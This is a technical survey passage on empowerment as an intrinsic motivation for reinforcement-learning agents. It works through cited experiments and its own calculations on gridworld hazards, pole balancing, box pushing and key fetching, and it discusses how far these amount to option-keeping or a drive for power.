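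Empowerment drops to zero only when the agent's last alternative disappears. In an example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and the hundredth leads somewhere else. The agent's empowerment is still one bit, however unlikely it is to find that exit by chance. If it picked actions at random, the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes would be only 0.08 bits, because it would almost never use the exit.

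Empowerment also counts death as an outcome. For example, an agent with a two-step horizon might be on a large floor that ends in a fatal drop, where every fall produces the same sensor reading. From the last row of cells before the drop, the agent can reach 9 cells or fall, which makes 10 outcomes. With a wall instead of the drop, it would have only 9. One row further back, it would have 13 outcomes with the drop and 12 with the wall. It would also have 13 in the open, so a greedy agent would keep two rows away from a wall but only one row away from a fatal drop.

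The agent still wouldn't jump, because its planner compares the states it could move to next, and the state after a fall scores zero. As long as its moves never fail, it is also safe standing one row from the edge.

The zero value for death is more robust under empowerment than under some related measures. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) discusses the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. Such agents avoid death in experiments because the researchers model it as a state in which nothing varies. The paper objects that physical death is closer to the opposite, since a body that falls apart can end up in far more arrangements than a living one. An agent that only maximized variety should then seek death.

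Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because it rewards only variety that the agent's actions control. After death, the uncertainty H(S) about later readings might be very large, but knowing the agent's actions would not reduce it, so H(S) − H(S|A) would still be zero.

### Running from a predator

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* includes two experiments in which an agent must avoid danger without external reward. Both use a five-step horizon and a greedy planner.

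In the first experiment, the agent and a predator are spheres rolling on a surface with friction in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent applies a force in some direction, and its state includes the position, velocity and angular momentum of both spheres. The predator follows the agent, and if it catches the agent, the simulation moves the agent to a random place. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* reports that empowerment was highest away from the predator and that the agent learned to escape. The evidence is the paths of the two spheres, which illustrate the behaviour but do not show how often it succeeded.

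The sensor also covers the predator, so an agent could gain control by leading the predator around. The danger of capture evidently outweighed this possible reason to stay close.

In this experiment, a captured agent survives and continues from a random place. It can't control where it goes after capture, so it can't use any action sequence that ends this way to produce different outcomes. The closer the predator is, the more sequences end in capture. The agent is avoiding unpredictability, which in this world also means avoiding the predator.

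An agent trapped in a corner could have higher empowerment if it were caught than if it stayed there, because capture would restart it somewhere else, probably at a distance from the predator. A designer who wanted the agent to avoid capture would have to make capture permanent.

In the second experiment, lava gradually fills a maze and resets the agent on contact. The agent saves itself by walling off a corridor with bricks. This confines it to a dead end, but leaves it more options than a maze full of lava would.

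### Noisy ground

An agent has less control on ground where its moves are unreliable, even if nothing there can hurt it. Suppose part of an open floor is icy, and the ice replaces half of the agent's moves with a random choice among its five actions. The agent then gets the intended result 60% of the time and each of the other four results 10% of the time. Its one-step empowerment is 0.55 bits, compared with 2.32 on dry floor. Even the closed end of a dry corridor scores higher, at 1 bit, because the agent can choose reliably between two cells there.

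Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that such noise may exist only in the agent's model of the world. An agent that has seldom visited a place can't predict what its actions will do there, so the place looks noisy and the agent stays away. Exploring it would improve the agent's model and give it more empowerment in the long run. But an agent guided only by its current estimates has no reason to go, so it may never discover that the place is predictable.

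An agent can misjudge noise even when its model is exact, as in the "dangerous" grid that Gregor and colleagues built. The grid has a safe corridor and a chessboard-like square. In the square, an agent that acts without looking soon loses track of which moves are valid. It can't wait there safely either, because standing still counts as a wrong move.

Suppose that valid moves fail three times in ten. The agent starts on a cell where it can move left or right. If its move succeeds, it lands on the other colour and has to go up or down next. If the move fails, it has to try left or right again. An agent that commits to its moves in advance has to assume that each one will succeed. It avoids the trap during a two-move plan with probability 0.7. During a six-move plan, it avoids the trap only if the first five moves all succeed, which has probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The longer the plan,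 the more likely the agent is to end up in the trap whatever it chooses, so its choice matters less.

An agent that checks the colour of its cell before each move never has to assume that its last move worked. If a move fails, the agent loses one step and tries again, so failures don't trap it. If no moves failed, it could end in any of 4 cells after two moves and any of 16 after six. Closed-loop control therefore reverses the preference, because the corridor offers few cells and the square is no longer dangerous.

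Planning further ahead doesn't make up for acting blind. In the tests by Gregor and colleagues on a 10 × 10 grid with random pushes, doubling the steps from 10 to 20 raised the number of states the blind agent could reliably reach from 3.7 to 4.1, and from 12.6 to 15.1 for the agent that looked.

An agent can make this mistake even if it responds to what it sees at every step. The agents that fled from the predator and the lava did respond this way, but they scored each state by imagining sequences of actions fixed in advance. Such an agent would avoid the dangerous square even if it could cross it safely, because it would score the square as if it had to cross without looking. Gregor and colleagues conclude that "one should not use open loop policies even to measure empowerment".

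Avoidance is positional option-keeping, the first of the four grades. The agent avoids a place because it would have fewer options there, and except for the bricks in the lava maze, it changes only its own position. Which places it avoids depends on how far ahead it looks and on whether the calculation lets it respond to noise.

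## Balancing a pole

A pole on a pivot can rest hanging down, where it settles again after a small push, or standing upright, where a small push makes it fall. Agents that maximise empowerment swing the pole up and balance it, with no reward for doing so. Although similar agents in gridworlds keep away from places where they could lose control, these agents favour the upright position because their own pushes have a larger effect there, and empowerment measures that effect.

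### Why continuous states need noise

A pole's state is its angle and angular velocity. Both vary continuously, so the agent can't count outcomes as it counts cells in a gridworld. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment can be infinite in a continuous world without noise. An agent that could choose any push and read the resulting angle perfectly could send unlimited information in the decimal places of a single push.

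Limiting the agent to a few actions makes empowerment finite but useless for comparing states. With five possible torques (turning forces) and three steps, there are 125 action sequences, and in an exact simulation almost every one leads to a slightly different state. Empowerment is therefore about log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits in every state, whether the pole is hanging or upright.

Klyubin and colleagues first computed empowerment for a pole in 2008, dividing the states into bins. Bins can create differences that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to different numbers, so it has one bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 and 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is zero.

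Later work adds random noise to the outcomes instead. Two outcomes count as different only to the extent that the agent can tell them apart despite the noise. The experimenter chooses the amount of noise, as well as the horizon and the sensor. Jung and colleagues explain that with too little noise, empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, and with too much, the agent can't distinguish the effects of its actions. They found a suitable amount for each task by trial and error.

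### The Gaussian channel

Small pushes change the pole's later state roughly in proportion to their size. If the noise follows a bell curve, the link from push to sensor reading is a Gaussian channel, one of the few continuous channels whose capacity has a known formula. For one push and one reading, it is

E = ½ log₂(1 + k²P/N)

Here k is the gain, the change in the reading per unit of push. P is the average squared size of the pushes, and N is the average squared size of the noise. P needs a limit, because otherwise the agent could choose pushes so different in strength that the noise would never cause one to be mistaken for another.

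An example made for this text shows how the gain depends on the pole's position. A frictionless pendulum has all its weight at the end of a 1-metre rod. The agent gives it a kick that changes its angular velocity, then reads only its angle t = 0.5 seconds later. The pendulum's natural angular frequency is ω = √(9.81 ÷ 1) ≈ 3.13 radians per second. Near upright, gravity pulls the pole further in the direction of the kick, so a kick of 1 radian per second changes the later angle by sinh(ωt)/ω ≈ 0.73 radians. Near hanging, gravity pulls the pole back, so the change is only sin(ωt)/ω ≈ 0.32 radians. Without gravity, it would be 0.5 radians.

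With kicks of about 0.1 radians per second, empowerment depends on the sensor's typical error as follows.

| Sensor error (radians) | Upright (bits) | Hanging (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.19 | 5.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 2.88 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

With a precise sensor, the upright position has about 1.2 bits more empowerment, or about 2.3 times as many distinguishable angles. More precision raises both values but hardly changes the difference, which depends more on the horizon. With a horizon of a tenth of a second, gravity has little time to act, so the difference is at most 0.05 bits.

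In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) add up empowerment over all horizons up to the length of an episode, giving longer ones less weight, instead of choosing a single horizon. This is meant to preserve differences between states that a long horizon alone would erase. They use the sum to train agents before giving them a goal, and report that the agents then learn later tasks faster. Their experiments use a gridworld, so they don't show whether the method would help with balancing a pole.

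When there are several pushes and readings, a matrix of gains replaces k. A standard decomposition splits the matrix into independent channels, and the agent divides its limited power among them, starting with the strongest. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) derives these gains from the sensitivity of each later state to each earlier action. It also shows that empowerment is closely related to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two nearly identical trajectories move apart. An empowerment-driven agent seeks states, such as an upright pole, where small actions lead to large differences later.

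### Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot

Jung and colleagues tested a greedy agent on three simulated systems. The agent had the equations of motion, so it could predict the outcome of every action sequence.

| Task | Choices at each step | Horizon | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Five torques at the pivot | 3 actions | 125 |
| Bicycle | Lean left or right, turn the handlebar left or right, or do nothing | 3 actions, each held for 4 simulation steps | 125 |
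| Acrobot (two linked rods with a motor at the middle joint) | Full torque either way, or a ready-made balancing action | 5 actions, each held for 4 simulation steps | 243 |

The pendulum's motor could exert 5 newton-metres of torque, while gravity exerts 9.81 newton-metres on the pole when it is horizontal. The motor was therefore too weak to lift the pole directly, and the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Although the agent looked only three 0.2-second actions ahead, or 0.6 seconds, it swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the rest of a 20-second run.

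For comparison, Jung and colleagues computed the best controller for reaching the upright position quickly and staying there. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from a stated goal through the whole range of states. The empowerment-driven agent behaved almost the same way as this controller, even though it had no goal and used only nearby states.

Salge and colleagues also report a successful swing-up, using the Gaussian approximation and five torques. The agent always chose the next state with the highest expected empowerment, yet its empowerment sometimes fell along the way. A moving pole can't keep both its position and its speed, so the agent has to leave its current state even if every next state has lower empowerment. This helps it cross regions of low empowerment where a greedy agent in a maze would stop. Nobody has established which systems let a greedy agent reach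 the best state in this way.

The bicycle moves at constant speed and counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. A fall is permanent and leaves the agent with no empowerment. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle with leans of up to 10 degrees and roll rates of up to 30 degrees per second in either direction. The agent kept it up for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts, and in many of the others a fall was physically unavoidable. The agent failed in one case it should have handled because of sampling error in the empowerment estimate, and a larger sample fixed this. They did not compare the agent with a purpose-built bicycle controller, so the test does not measure how well it rides beyond avoiding falls.

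The acrobot resembles a gymnast who hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and balanced it there. Full torque in either direction is too crude to hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a balancing action from a standard controller designed for that position. Empowerment explains the swing-up, which the standard controller couldn't do, but that controller supplied the fine control.

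The extra action may also have made the handstand more attractive, because it gives the agent a third choice only near the handstand. Elsewhere, it produces full torque in one direction or the other, which duplicates an existing choice. Over five steps, empowerment can't exceed 5 bits with two choices per step, but with three the limit is 7.92 bits.

Tiomkin and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. Their agent also controlled a double pendulum through its middle joint, but it had no ready-made balancing action and chose its torque by empowerment. It brought both links upright and kept them there. It balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart. On a single pendulum, with a horizon of half a second and a maximum torque of 1 newton-metre, the agent took about 13 seconds to swing the pole up, then needed only very small torques to keep the pole upright.

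### Learning to balance from experience

In a second pendulum experiment by Jung and colleagues, the agent had to learn the equations of motion from its own movements. It used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The less certain the agent was about an outcome, the closer that outcome's score was to the maximum possible empowerment. This bonus for uncertainty drew the agent towards unfamiliar states, which an agent guided by empowerment alone tends to avoid.

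The agent reached stable performance after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was penalized for being away from the upright position, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states into a grid. RMAX performed somewhat better in the end, as measured by that penalty.

The difference in speed overstates the advantage of empowerment because it also reflects the different learning methods. The Gaussian process generalises from a few movements to similar states, while RMAX had to visit nearly every grid cell. RMAX also had to discover the cost, which was the same almost everywhere except close to the goal.

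In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to estimate the gains of the Gaussian channel from experience. They compared this method with two earlier estimators, one from *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. All three kept a ball near the middle of a box, but only the new method consistently balanced a pendulum. It also worked when the agent saw only 64 × 64-pixel images, while the older estimator failed to give the upright position a high value. An agent may therefore leave a pole hanging because it estimates empowerment poorly, even if its true empowerment is highest when the pole is upright.

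Learning took much longer than with Jung's method. The empowerment map settled after about 200,000 steps and the agent's behaviour after about a million. On a cart with a pole, the agent learned about as fast as one rewarded for every reduction in the pole's angle from upright, and its final performance was similar. Zhao and colleagues also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, using a horizon of 64 steps. They compared that result only with random actions, which made the robot fall, so it is little evidence of how the agent would compare with a purpose-built controller.

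### When empowerment does not select the upright position

In the pendulum maps that Salge and colleagues discuss, the upright position always had high empowerment. But with long time steps, raising the motor's power limit created a new region of high empowerment around the hanging position, and an agent that started there stayed. Other settings made the pendulum swing back and forth indefinitely.

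This happens because the number of usable channels depends on power. Suppose one state has two channels with gains of 4 and 0.5, another has two channels with gains of 2, and the noise in each channel has a variance of 1. With a total power of 1, the agent can use only the stronger channel in the first state, but it still gets 2.04 bits there, compared with 1.58 in the second. With a power of 10, it gets 3.81 bits in the first state and 4.39 in the second. The agent therefore prefers the state with one very sensitive channel when its power is low and the state with two fairly good channels when its power is high.

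Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent with a strong motor does not need to leave the bottom because it can reach every relevant state from there. This is plausible, but the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the time step grows. They also note that a real motor has a fixed maximum force rather than a limit on average power. The exact point at which the hanging position has higher empowerment may therefore differ for a real pendulum.

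The upright position's advantage also depends on the source of the noise. Tiomkin and colleagues observe that random disturbances to the pole go through the same dynamics as the agent's pushes. Suppose the angle sensor in the earlier example is perfect, but a random gust a tenth as strong as the agent's kick strikes at the same moment. The upright pole amplifies the kick and the gust equally, so the agent has 3.33 bits in both positions and no reason to prefer either. Being upright helps when the noise is in the sensor, because it makes the effects of the agent's pushes larger compared with that noise.

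Jung and colleagues give a simpler case: if the task were to hold the pole at an oblique angle, an empowerment-driven agent would still move it upright. They reply that balancing upright is the more natural task. That is reasonable for a pendulum, but the agent did so well against purpose-built controllers because the experimenters' goal in these tests was to keep a system balanced at an unstable point, which is also where empowerment tends to be highest. The results don't show that the agent would do well on control tasks with other goals.

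### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer reported a similar result in 2013 with a different quantity. Their causal entropic force pushes a system towards states from which more future paths are open, and it balanced a pole on a simulated cart. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that the principle treats all available future paths as equally likely. The principle therefore also counts variety that arises by chance, which empowerment leaves out. Tiomkin and colleagues define a version closer to empowerment, in which the agent chooses only the first action and variety it doesn't control isn't counted. With this version, the pendulum swung up in about 10 seconds.

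Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the original force should not balance a pole. If random disturbances are equally strong in every state, each step adds the same amount of uncertainty, given the step before. The total uncertainty over a path is then the same whether the pole starts upright or hanging, so there is no force in either direction. Kappen allows that a continuous-time version might produce a force, but only with a reference motion that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. This is a serious objection to their explanation of the pole result, but it doesn't apply to empowerment with sensor noise, because the effect of the agent's push on the sensor reading differs between the two positions.

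In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, Canessa (2013) also calls the broader claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

### Whether balancing shows a drive for power

The agent spends many seconds reaching the state where its actions have the greatest effect. This is by definition a drive for power if power means control over what happens next, because empowerment measures that control. But the agent acquires nothing by balancing the pole. It holds no object, its motor is no stronger at the top, and it has the same options after twenty seconds of balancing as after one. Its position isn't secure either, since an upright pole is as sensitive to a gust of wind as to the agent's push. The agent keeps its options open by holding a posture, as a gridworld agent does by staying in a particular cell.

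Energy is the closest thing to a resource in this task. Raising a 1-kilogram weight from the bottom of a 1-metre pendulum to the top takes 19.6 joules, which the agent builds up over several swings. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent's empowerment is highest when the pole is upright and still, so it stops there. An agent that valued having more energy would instead keep adding it, spinning the pole ever faster.

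## Pushing boxes

In an empty room, an agent can raise its empowerment only by changing its own position. A box that slides when the agent walks into it gives the agent something else to control. If the agent's sensor registers where the box is, ending in the same position can count as two or more outcomes, depending on where the box ends up.

### Two steps beside one box

The smallest case, worked out here as an illustration, is an agent on an endless floor with a box in the next cell to the east. The agent can step in four directions or stand still, and it looks two steps ahead. Without the box, it could reach 13 cells, so its empowerment would be 3.70 bits.

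If the box is fixed, the agent can't enter the box's cell, and it can't reach the cell behind the box because the way round takes four steps. That leaves 11 reachable cells, or 3.46 bits.

If the agent can push the box, walking east moves both of them one cell east, so all 13 cells are within reach again. When the sensor reports both positions, each outcome is a pair, and three of the agent's final positions can go with two different box positions:

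- **The starting cell.** The agent can stand still, or push the box and step back.
- **The cell to the north-east.** The agent can walk round by the north and leave the box alone, or push the box and then step north.
- **The cell to the south-east.** The same two routes exist on the other side.

The other ten positions each go with one box position, so there are 16 outcomes and exactly 4 bits.

### One box, fixed or pushable, seen or unseen

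Klyubin and colleagues mapped five-step empowerment around a single box on an infinite grid. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor detected the box's position.

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A recount for this report reproduces both ends of these ranges and shows how empowerment changes with distance from the box. It covers cells in a straight line from the box, for an agent that senses the box.

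| Agent's position | Outcomes, fixed box | Outcomes, pushable box | Empowerment, pushable box (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On top of the box | 61 | 221 | 7.79 |
| 1 cell away | 58 | 179 | 7.48 |
| 2 cells away | 58 | 108 | 6.75 |
| 3 cells away | 58 | 76 | 6.25 |
| 4 cells away | 59 | 64 | 6.00 |
| 5 cells away | 60 | 61 | 5.93 |

A fixed box barely reduces the number of outcomes an agent can reach. When the box is one to three cells away, the agent loses only the box's own cell and the two furthest cells behind it. A pushable box nearly triples the number of outcomes for an agent right beside it, but the effect fades quickly with distance. From five cells away, the agent can reach the box and push it once with its last step, but it has no more outcomes than it would on an empty floor.

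Seeing a fixed box makes no difference to the agent's empowerment, because the sensor reports the same box position after every action sequence. With a pushable box, the reported position depends on what the agent did. Salge and colleagues point out that seeing the box lets the agent tell apart states of the world it could already produce, but does not let it produce more of them. They add that an agent that lost the ability to move the box might as well lose the ability to sense it.

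The map for the unseen pushable box is flat partly because the floor is endless. The box always moves when pushed, so it never affects where the agent can go. In a walled room, a box stuck against a wall would block the agent, so the agent's position would depend on the box even without a sensor for it.

### Choosing what the agent senses

The box is therefore worth either 1.55 bits or nothing to the agent beside it, depending on one line in the sensor's definition. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on moving around could compute empowerment over its location alone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes the choice of what the agent senses into the formula as a matrix C. This matrix multiplies the full future state X to give the sensed output Y = CX, and only control over Y counts towards empowerment.

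Experiments with a simulated robot gripper in *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2020) show how strongly such a choice can shape learned behaviour. The reward was the mutual information between a property of the gripper and a property of an object. When the reward linked the gripper's position to the object's position, the agent learned to control where the object was. When it linked the gripper's position to the object's rotation, the agent learned to turn the object. When it linked their velocities, the agent learned nothing. This reward is related to empowerment but is not a channel capacity, so the results support the point about sensors but do not test empowerment itself.

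### From maps to an agent beside the box

Klyubin and colleagues only mapped empowerment. No agent acted on the values, and the box moved only in the calculation. Anthony and colleagues also only mapped empowerment in the box world where they compared it with closeness centrality in 2008. For horizons of three, five and seven steps, they found the highest value on top of the box. From there the agent can step down on any side and start pushing, but it can't climb back up. An agent that followed the map would therefore have to stop in a cell next to the box.

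Judging by the five-step counts, a greedy agent beside the box would probably either stand still or push. Stepping back would reduce its outcomes from 179 to 108, and stepping sideways, to a cell diagonal to the box, would reduce them to 150. Standing still would keep the count at 179, and so would pushing, because the box moves ahead and the agent ends up beside it again. On an endless floor, an agent that broke this tie at random would push the box half the time, always in the same direction. An observer might think the agent was delivering the box somewhere, but it would have no preference about where the box went.

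### Rooms seen as images

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) maps empowerment in four rooms: one empty, one with a fixed box, one with a movable box and one with a row of four movable boxes. The agent looked five steps ahead and learned to estimate empowerment from images of the room. Empowerment was low around the fixed box, high around the single movable box, and highest around the row in the fourth room.

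The maps are the only results for these rooms, so no result shows an agent approaching or pushing a box. The maps are also estimates that were not checked against exact values. That check covered only rooms with nothing to move and at most 400 states. Movable objects make exact calculation much harder because they multiply the number of possible arrangements. A 20 × 20 floor has 159,600 arrangements with an agent and one box, and more than 400 billion with an agent and four identical boxes.

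The paper also presents images as a way to avoid choosing a state representation by hand. The agent takes account of every object it sees, so the designer can't forget to include the box. But using images is still a choice of sensor, and it treats everything visible as worth controlling. Computing empowerment over such images would give the agent a reason to stay near any movable object in view.

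Later learned agents can look further ahead. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues define empowerment over states many steps into the future, so a box that is out of range for a five-step agent could still influence their agent.

### A box in the doorway

The agent in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) chooses actions that move boxes. The setting resembles Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked targets, but has no targets or reward. The agent starts in a room whose only doorway is blocked by a box. It must choose two of the 256 possible four-move plans.

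Anthony selected plans using soft-horizon empowerment rather than ordinary empowerment. This method adds a second horizon of m steps to measure what the agent could still do after completing each plan. It groups plans that lead to similar sets of futures, then keeps the plan with the best prospects from each group.

In 1,000 runs with m = 3, 95.3% of the results were split almost evenly between two kinds of plan. One pushed the box to the left or right of the doorway, clearing the way, and the other pushed it into the doorway, blocking the agent's path. The method grouped the left and right pushes together as versions of the same strategy.

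When the agent looked two steps further ahead, with m = 5, it usually waited in front of the doorway instead of opening it. In 92.7% of the results, it left the box untouched, so it could still push the box to either side later. Standing just below the box gave it 38 outcomes (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the door. Anthony describes clearing the door as the intuitive human choice, so the agent behaved less like a person with the longer horizon, even though the calculation covered its options more fully.

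### Three trapped boxes

Anthony's second scenario has three boxes, each in a small side room where a careless push can trap it permanently. The agent chose four 14-move plans from about 268 million possible sequences, only 13 of which recovered a box as fully as possible. The experiment used a second horizon of five steps and was run 100 times.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered as fully as possible | 81% of runs | 43% | 69% |
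| Recovered fully or to within one step | 93% | 53% | 82% |

Box 2 did worst because 14 moves are too few to get it all the way through its doorway. All three boxes were fully recovered in 35% of runs, and at least two in 58%. Combined with the figures for single boxes, this implies that every run recovered at least one.

The four plans are alternatives that all begin from the same position, and the agent could carry out only one of them. A run that "recovered" three boxes found three separate ways to free one box each, not a way to bring all three into the main room.

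The 268 million sequences lead to only 229 different end states, and Anthony's method kept one sequence for each end state before choosing among them. This made the search easier than the number of sequences implies. Even so, a random choice of four end states would include any particular one less than 2% of the time, so the agent clearly favoured plans that freed a box.

### Pushing a box into a corner

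Anthony explains that the agent loses some control as soon as it traps a box. The counting rule measures how much. Under the usual Sokoban rules, as described in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent can't pull boxes, and if a wall or another box blocks a push, neither the agent nor the box moves. A box in a corner can never leave it, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

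Suppose that an agent with a two-step horizon pushes a box along the wall of a large room towards a corner.

| Free cells between box and corner wall | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 0 (box in the corner) | 7 | 2.81 |

Part of this decline occurs because the agent is also approaching the corner. Without a box in the room, it would have 9 and 8 outcomes in the last two positions. The box therefore adds one outcome while it can still slide and removes one once it is stuck. A greedy agent would stop with two free cells left, since the next push already lowers its empowerment.

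The loss of empowerment depends on the rules of the world. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a gridworld in which a helper can act to increase another agent's empowerment. One option lets the helper pull boxes as well as push them. A box in a corner would then not be stuck there permanently, so pushing it there would reduce empowerment less.

### Whether the agent gathers boxes

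An agent that waits next to a box prefers to be near the box but doesn't keep it. If the agent could no longer push the box or sense its movements, it would have no reason to stay. This is the second of the four grades, moving objects without keeping them, although in the maps the agent only has a reason to be close enough to push the box.

More than one box can still be better than one. The following counts are again for two steps on an endless floor. Each box starts in a cell next to the agent, and when there are two, they start on opposite sides.

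| Boxes beside the agent | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from the last box (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3.70 | – |
| 1 | 16 | 4.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.32 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 21 | 4.39 | 0.07 |

A second box gives the agent another position to control, but each box also closes off routes the agent could have walked without pushing anything. The limit for two steps is 21 outcomes, because pushing and then waiting has the same result as waiting and then pushing. The agent has already reached that limit, so a fifth box would add no outcomes.

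An agent could bring boxes together to get this benefit. Suppose one box is directly east of the agent and another is one cell north of that box. The agent has 16 outcomes, the same as with one box. If it pushes the first box east, it moves into the cell south of the second and has a box on two sides, which gives it 18 outcomes. A greedy agent would make that push. A planner that looks further ahead could have a reason to push a box across the floor until it was near another.

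This is the closest empowerment comes to gathering boxes, and it happens because the horizon is short. An agent gains from having boxes nearby only if it couldn't otherwise reach and move them in time. With a longer horizon, it could cross the room and push a box, so the box would add to its empowerment without being brought closer. Piling the boxes up could then reduce the agent's options, because boxes block one another.

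The experiments provide little evidence either way. The map of the four-box room shows high empowerment around the row, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from having four boxes instead of one. Anthony considers a floor with dozens of evenly spaced boxes and a horizon that covers only the nearest. He expects many small peaks of equal empowerment, one near each box. A greedy agent would stop at the first peak it reached and have no reason to visit or move the other boxes.

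The agent can't hold a box, so if boxes did end up together, it would be because of where the agent could push them. An agent that can pick up a block faces a different choice, even in Salge and colleagues' block world, where it can carry only one at a time. By contrast, the Sokoban player in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* pushes boxes to particular places because it was trained with a reward for doing so. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 more when all four are on targets.

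## Picking up a key to open a door

A box adds to an agent's options only while the agent stays near it, but the agent can carry a key away and use it to unlock a door elsewhere. The agent may therefore have a reason to pick up the key and keep it.

### A key at the end of a corridor

This invented example has four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The key is in cell 0, and a locked door separates cell 3 from three more cells. The agent can step left or right or stand still, and in cell 0 it can also pick up or put down the key. While holding the key, it can walk freely through the door. It looks three steps ahead and senses its position and whether it is holding the key.

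Without the key, an agent in cell 3 can end in any of four cells. From cell 2 it can also walk to cell 0 and pick up the key on its third step, a fifth outcome. Cell 1 gives six outcomes and cell 0 gives seven, so a greedy agent walks to the key.

| Outcomes within three steps | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Holding the key, three cells behind the door | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
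| Holding the key, open ground behind the door | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

The key attracts the agent because the agent gains control over whether the key is in its hand. The door plays no part, since the agent has only two steps left after picking up the key in cell 0 and can get no further than cell 2. A key that fitted no lock would therefore attract it just as strongly.

The lock matters only once the agent holds the key. With a working key, the agent keeps its 7 outcomes on the way to cell 3, whereas with a useless key or no key, they fall to 4. But the agent already has 7 outcomes when it stands empty-handed beside the key, so it gains nothing by picking the key up.

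That changes if there is open ground behind the door. Suppose the door is in a long wall and opens from the corridor onto an endless floor. An agent in cell 3 with the key can reach nine cells outside as well as the four in the corridor, so it has 13 outcomes (3.70 bits). Without the key it would have 4 (2 bits). Outside, the number rises to 25. From the fourth cell beyond the door, the key no longer makes a difference, because the agent couldn't get back to the door within three steps.

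Even here, a greedy agent's success depends on how it breaks ties. Picking up the key leaves it with seven reachable outcomes, and so does the first step back along the corridor. If it breaks ties by standing still, it will stay beside the key forever. A planner that adds up future empowerment would take the key to reach the open ground.

With a horizon of four steps, the greedy agent doesn't depend on luck to pick up the key and walk back with it, because each action raises its empowerment. The agent can reach 8 outcomes when it is beside the key and 9 once it has picked the key up. Walking back to cells 1, 2 and 3 raises the number to 11, 15 and then 21.

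A horizon can also be too long for the key to affect empowerment. With three cells behind the door, the agent has four possible positions without the key and seven with it, which makes eleven states. An agent with a ten-step horizon can get from any state to any other, so its empowerment is the same with or without the key.

### An agent that fetches the key

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues trained an agent that fetched a key. The agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with walls, where its moves never failed and it could enter some cells only with the key. The key was at the top of a hallway, in cell (0, 2), and the agent could pick it up or put it down only there.

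They trained it to seek empowerment by the same method as in the open room, but with 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state and a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent takes 99 steps on average before it stops.

The agent started at the bottom of the hallway, in cell (4, 2), without the key. It went to the key, picked it up and walked back to the centre of the grid, cell (2, 2). The shortest way to the key runs through the centre, so the agent had to pass the best position in the room and come back to it with the key, which takes at least seven actions.

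The horizon is long enough that an agent at the centre without the key can still fetch it and then enter the closed cells. The trip there and back takes at least five actions, and the agent has a 5% chance of stopping before it finishes (1 − 0.99⁵). Already holding the key avoids that delay. An agent holding the key would have to walk back and put it down to reach a state that requires empty hands, but more states require the key than require its absence, because the agent can enter the closed cells only if it holds the key.

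This is the clearest case so far of an agent acquiring something because of empowerment. The agent got no reward for the key or for entering the closed cells, and it kept the key while standing in a cell it could have entered without the key. The setting makes the choice easy, though, because it has only one object, no noise, and special actions for picking the object up and putting it down. In Crafter, a far larger world, agents trained by Ji and colleagues gather several kinds of material and make tools from them.

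### A map that changes when the agent has the key

In 2015, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* mapped empowerment in an environment where a door separates two rooms and the agent can collect a key that opens it. As with the boxes, the horizon is five steps and the agent works from images of the rooms.

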